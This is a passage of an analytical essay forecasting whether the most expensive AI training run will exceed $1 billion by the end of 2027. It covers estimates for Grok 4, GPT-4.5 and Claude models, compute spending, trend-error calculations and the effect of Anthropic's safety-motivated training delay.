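A limit on AI capabilities would strengthen the first effect. Under Pachocki's proposal for pacing AI development, companies would base common limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A company at the limit would have no use for a larger pretraining run, so every algorithmic improvement would let it reach the same loss for less money. But Kaplan notes that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage. A company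 could spend the money it saved on that stage, and the cost of the whole run could keep growing.

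## What the largest runs have cost, and a corrected forecast for 2027

By early December 2026, nobody had shown that any AI model's final training run had cost a billion dollars. The highest central estimate was $490 million, for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025. The hardware used to train the largest models had certainly already cost more than a billion dollars to buy, and their whole development probably had too.

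### Estimates for the largest models

Epoch AI estimated the cost of Grok 4 in two ways, both based on 246 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. Renting the chips at $1.90 to $2.20 an hour would cost about $490 million. The amortized cost, which counts the value the hardware lost during the run plus 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, also comes to $490 million. Electricity accounts for only $25–62 million of the amortized cost, at 8 to 20 cents a kilowatt-hour.

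Cottier and colleagues found that rental prices gave about twice the amortized cost on average, but for Grok 4 the two methods now roughly agree. Their agreement doesn't confirm the figure of 246 million hours, because both methods use it. Epoch AI inferred that figure from details of an earlier model, Grok 3, and from xAI's public statements, which are often vague. Cottier and colleagues were 90% confident that the true cost of a model trained on Nvidia's chips would be between 0.3 and 4 times their estimate. If the same range applies here, there is about an 18% chance that Grok 4 cost more than a billion dollars.

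Training OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, would have cost about $400 million at rental prices, based on the middle of Epoch AI's ranges for the number of chips, the length of the run and the hourly price. The high ends of all three ranges give $1.2 billion, but a cost that high is very unlikely, because Epoch AI gives each quantity a 10% chance of exceeding the top of its range. If the three errors are independent, the chance that the run cost more than $1 billion is about 3%.

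Poleg's *The price of the frontier* tracks the record training cost in Epoch AI's database, in 2023 dollars. In July 2026 the record was still in the hundreds of millions, roughly ten times GPT-4's cost. If it had grown 2.4-fold a year, it would have been about 18 times GPT-4's cost. The database covers only some models, so a more expensive run may be missing. That month, Epoch AI listed Grok 4 as the largest known run by computation, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

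The hardware used for the largest runs has probably cost more than $1 billion to buy. GPT-4.5 used at least 40,000 H100s by Epoch AI's low estimate. These would have cost $1.2 billion even at $31,000 each, the price Cottier and colleagues calculated for an installed A100, an older and cheaper chip. Development cost has probably passed $1 billion too. Multiplying Grok 4's cost by 2.2, Cottier and colleagues' factor for experiments and failed attempts, gives $1.1 billion, excluding staff costs.

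### How large Anthropic's runs were

On December 4, 2026, Kaplan published data on Anthropic's models going back to 2023. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set performance records, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Many took considerably less. Public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

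Anthropic disclosed computation and not cost, so the dollar figure requires a conversion. In the number format developers have commonly used for training, an H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but it spends part of its time waiting for data. A reasonable assumption is that a developer gets 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Then

10²⁶ FLOP ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours.

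At $2 an hour, that costs about $140 million. If Anthropic paid similar prices, most Claude models of 2026 cost less than a third as much as Grok 4.

The conversion is approximate. It gives $690 million for Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP instead of $490 million, because Epoch AI's figures imply that xAI got about 5.6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second from each chip. At that speed, 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $100 million. Newer chips may lower the cost, although rental prices rose 30% during 2026.

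The word "most" allows for a few much larger models, which matter most to a forecast of the largest run. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates model sizes on LessWrong, pointed this out in a comment on backslashN's post. He thinks the statement is consistent with Anthropic having used more than 10²⁶ FLOP for its strongest models, Mythos and Fable, and probably for Opus 5.5. He used 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP as a working figure for Fable 5.0 and guessed 1.5 × 10²⁷ for the next model, which Anthropic plans to start pretraining in January 2027.

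Nesov's numbers are an outsider's guesses, and the disclosure had just shown how far off such guesses can be. He had expected the leading models of 2027 to be trained with 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, counted at lower numerical precision, and he halved his estimate of the hardware behind the Opus 4 models from 50,000 H100s to about 25,000. The table lists his figures beside the better-supported ones.

| Model | Computation (FLOP) | Cost of the final run | Cost measure | Basis |
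|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (2025) | About 2.7 × 10²⁶ | $400 million | Rental | Estimated cost, computation calculated from chip-hours |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | $490 million | Rental and amortized | Both estimated |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | Under 10²⁶ | Under $140 million | Rental | Disclosed computation, calculated cost |
| Claude Fable 5.0 (2026) | 3 × 10²⁶ | $420 million | Rental | Forum guess, calculated cost |
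| Anthropic's next model (2027) | 1.5 × 10²⁷ | $2.1 billion | Rental | Forum guess, calculated cost |

The last figure assumes H100s cost $2 an hour. If a dollar buys 38% more computation each year for two years, the same run would cost about $1.1 billion. Nesov's guess therefore implies that the next model would cost close to $1 billion, perhaps well over.

Anthropic's statement also covers only released models. 凤凰网 reports that Kaplan's charts end with three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model predicted text much better than its predecessors after pretraining and scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. But a better model doesn't necessarily require a larger training run, and Nesov suspects that even the strongest of the three improved because of better methods, not greater size.

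### Why companies spend so much more

Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to 钛媒体's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026), a Chinese business news item about the company's filing. That would pay for about 70 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at $140 million each. The annual rate is almost $40 billion. By You's estimate, spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

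Higher prices explain part of the increase. About $5 billion of the $9.9 billion went to short-term computing, which cost Anthropic considerably more than the same computing would have under multi-year contracts. A company that needs computing quickly can therefore spend much more without doing much more computation.

A large part of the computing bill pays for serving customers, which grows with the number of users and how much they ask of the models. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $2.7 billion on serving in 2025 and had revenue of $4.5 billion, so serving cost 60 cents per dollar of revenue. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At the 2025 rate, serving would have cost $10.2 billion that quarter, more than the company's whole computing bill of $9.9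 billion. Serving must therefore have become cheaper relative to revenue, but it could still have made up a large part of the bill.

Research is the other large expense. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on computing for research and development in 2025, 42% of its expenses. The share was 45% at the Chinese developer MiniMax over the first nine months of the year and 59% at Z.ai over the first six. Most of this computing probably goes to experiments, as it did at OpenAI in 2024, when final training runs used about a tenth of it.

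AI itself may increase the number of experiments worth running. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which progress in software is proportional to

(research labor)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

If AI tools double the work that researchers get done, progress rises by only 46%, because researchers have to wait for chips to test the extra ideas. If computing also doubles, so does progress. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive therefore has a strong incentive to expand its research computing in proportion. This argument does not imply that the final training run must grow.

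Companies also train many models a year and keep improving old ones. In the year to March 2025, OpenAI released or announced GPT-4.5, GPT-4o, a smaller GPT-4o, the video generator Sora Turbo, and several models trained to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI assumed that each of these reasoning models took 1% to 30% as much computation as the model it started from. Such further training can make a model more capable even when its pretraining result barely changes. In Kaplan's data, three successive versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) predicted text almost equally well after pretraining, but their scores on Anthropic's index of capabilities rose from 130 to 133 and then to 140. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 149 on the same index, while GPT-4.5 scored 137 despite having a better pretraining result.

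The hardware has kept growing, though. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3-fold a year. If the computation a dollar buys grows 38% a year, spending on the largest site has grown about 2.4-fold a year, the same rate Cottier and colleagues found for training runs up to 2023. Developers seem to have kept to that trend in building data centers, but the largest known final training run has not grown since July 2025.

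Developers could therefore train a much more expensive model fairly soon if they thought it worthwhile. Outsiders mostly have to guess how much of a company's computing goes into final runs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public should be able to follow how developers allocate their computing, and regular figures on this would improve the forecast more than any overrun data.

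### A delay for safety

Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve alignment and security, according to the passage by Dario Amodei that StanislavKrym quotes. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no incident had forced the decision and that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary.

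Construction projects run late because of difficult ground, strikes, missing permits or late deliveries. Nuclear plants come closest to Anthropic's case, since safety rules have delayed many of them, but a regulator usually imposes those delays. Anthropic apparently had what it needed to begin and chose to wait because the finished model might cause harm or be stolen and misused. Flyvbjerg's data have no category for voluntary delays of this kind, and a forecaster can't use railway projects to estimate how often they will happen or how long they will last.

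Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The effect on the cost trend is small. At 2.4-fold annual growth, a six-week delay lowers the cost of the largest run on a given date by about 10%. Anthropic also announced an experimental 14-day wait between training a model that advances the state of the art and using it for research on more capable models. If each wait delayed the next large run by the full two weeks, it would lower the cost by a further 3%.

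The effect also depends on other companies, because a pause at Anthropic doesn't change the record for the most expensive model if xAI or Google was going to set it anyway. OpenAI paused in 2026 after a security breach, which makes a general slowdown more plausible.

### The forecast without corrections

Extending the original trend to the end of 2027 gives a high figure. GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023, growing 2.4-fold a year for 4.8 years, becomes about $2.7 billion. The formula for trend errors by Farmer and Lafond, with eight yearly changes behind the growth rate and yearly shocks of s = 0.5, gives a variance of

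0.25 × (4.8 + 4.8²/8) = 1.92

in the logarithm of the cost. The standard deviation is 1.39, or a factor of four. A billion dollars lies 0.71 standard deviations below the forecast, so the chance that the largest run will exceed it is about 76%.

The same trend gave a forecast of $1.1 billion for the start of 2027. A month before that date, the most expensive run known to outsiders had cost $490 million, so the forecast was too high by a factor of 2.2. That is less than the factor of 3.4 that the formula gave as the typical error for a forecast made almost four years ahead. Adding the average IT overrun of 73% would have raised the forecast to $1.9 billion and the error to a factor of 3.9.

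### Starting from a newer run

If costs follow a random walk, the best starting point for a forecast made in December 2026 is the latest reliable cost, Grok 4's $490 million, rather than GPT-4's. The date used for Grok 4's cost makes a large difference to the forecast. The table applies 2.4-fold growth to the end of 2027 from several starting points and includes only the trend error.

| Starting point | Starting cost | Trend at the end of 2027 | Chance of exceeding $1 billion |
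|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | $40 million | $2.7 billion | 76% |
| Grok 4, at its release in July 2025 | $490 million | $4.3 billion | 95% |
| Grok 4, as the record in December 2026 | $490 million | $1.25 billion | 66% |
| A 10²⁶-FLOP model, December 2026 | $140 million | $360 million | 3% |

The second row starts from July 2025 and assumes that the record has kept growing since then. On that assumption, it would have reached $1.7 billion by December 2026, but no published evidence points to such a run. The seventeen months without a known increase are evidence about the trend that the second row leaves out. The last row errs in the opposite direction because it uses the cost of a typical Claude model as the cost of the industry's largest run.

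The third row is the most defensible. It starts from a record of $490 million in December 2026, and growth resumes from there. Between GPT-4 and that date, the record grew by a factor of just under 2.0 a year, which is slower than the fitted rate but close to the lower end of that rate's interval.

The 66% chance still leaves out the uncertainty in Grok 4's estimated cost. Including the range of 0.3 to 4 times the estimate raises the standard deviation from 0.55 to 0.96 and lowers the chance to 59%. The central forecast remains $1.25 billion, but the typical error grows from a factor of 1.7 to 2.6.

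Finally, the trend has to shift later to account for unusual delays, since it already includes the usual ones. If the whole industry loses six weeks, the forecast falls to $1.13 billion and the chance of a billion-dollar run falls to 55%. If it loses six months, the forecast is about $810 million and the chance is about 40%.

### The result by each measure

The next table repeats the calculation for the other measures, with the six-week delay. It uses an assumed growth rate of 2.5-fold a year for rental cost and applies the 2.4-fold rate to development cost as well. The starting figure for development cost is about $2 billion, which is Grok 4's $1.1 billion plus staff costs, based on the cost shares that Cottier and colleagues estimated.

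| Measure | December 2026 | End of 2027 | Chance of exceeding $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amortized training cost | $490 million | $1.1 billion | 55% |
| Cloud rental | $490 million | $1.2 billion | 57% |
| Development cost | $2 billion | $4.5 billion | 93% |
| Acquisition cost | Over $1.2 billion | Higher | Already exceeded |

Development cost is the least precise figure, since nobody has published a breakdown for Grok 4, and staff may well account for a smaller share now that companies spend so much on chips. But companies' total research budgets also suggest that a billion dollars for one model is no longer unusual. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024.

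The chance that amortized cost reaches a billion dollars by 2027 is close to even because the central forecast is close to that amount, so the width of the range matters less than it did for the original forecast. Raising the yearly shocks from 0.5 to 0.69, the higher of the two values from Farmer and Lafond's fits, leaves the chance at about 55%. The growth rate matters more. The chance is 48% at 2.0-fold growth a year and 70% at the 3.5-fold that Epoch AI reported in November 2026. If prices have risen 10% since 2023, setting the threshold at a billion 2023 dollars lowers the chance by only about four percentage points.

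The forecast depends most on the starting cost. The chance rises to about 81% if the most expensive run so far cost twice the estimate for Grok 4, and falls to 27% if it cost half the estimate. The true cost could be higher because OpenAI, Google or xAI may have finished a larger run that outsiders haven't noticed or whose size they have misjudged. It could be lower because outsiders estimated Grok 4 from evidence about as thin as they had for Claude models, and Kaplan disclosed that public estimates for those were typically too high. His disclosure makes it more likely that they overestimated Grok 4 too, though it doesn't show that they did.

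### What known plans add

The calculation so far doesn't account for developers' plans for 2027. The clearest example is Anthropic's next model. If pretraining starts in January and takes 90 to 165 days, as Epoch AI estimated for GPT-4.5, it will end between April and the end of June. That leaves about six months for reinforcement learning in 2027. The six-week delay shouldn't push the end of this run past 2027, though a second, much longer delay could.

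Whether the run will cost a billion dollars is less certain. At Nesov's guess of 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, it would cost $1.1 billion to $2.1 billion, depending on how much cheaper computation has become, but he lowered his expectations after the disclosure and may have to do so again. Half as much computation would cost roughly $550 million to $1 billion. Other companies could also set the record, because their data centers have grown quickly enough to make a run several times the size of Grok 4 physically possible.

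These plans justify raising the forecast from 55% to perhaps 60%. Going much higher would require evidence that a developer has committed the chips to a single run of that size, which the published spending figures can't provide because they combine research, training and serving. A much lower forecast would make sense if there were reason to think that the pauses of 2026 will continue through most of 2027, or that developers no longer gain enough from larger runs to pay for them.

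Even then, outsiders may not know at the end of 2027 whether the forecast was right. A company could finish the run in the autumn and announce the model the following year, without publishing its cost. An estimate of $1.1 billion with the usual margin of error would leave a real chance that the true cost was below $1 billion.
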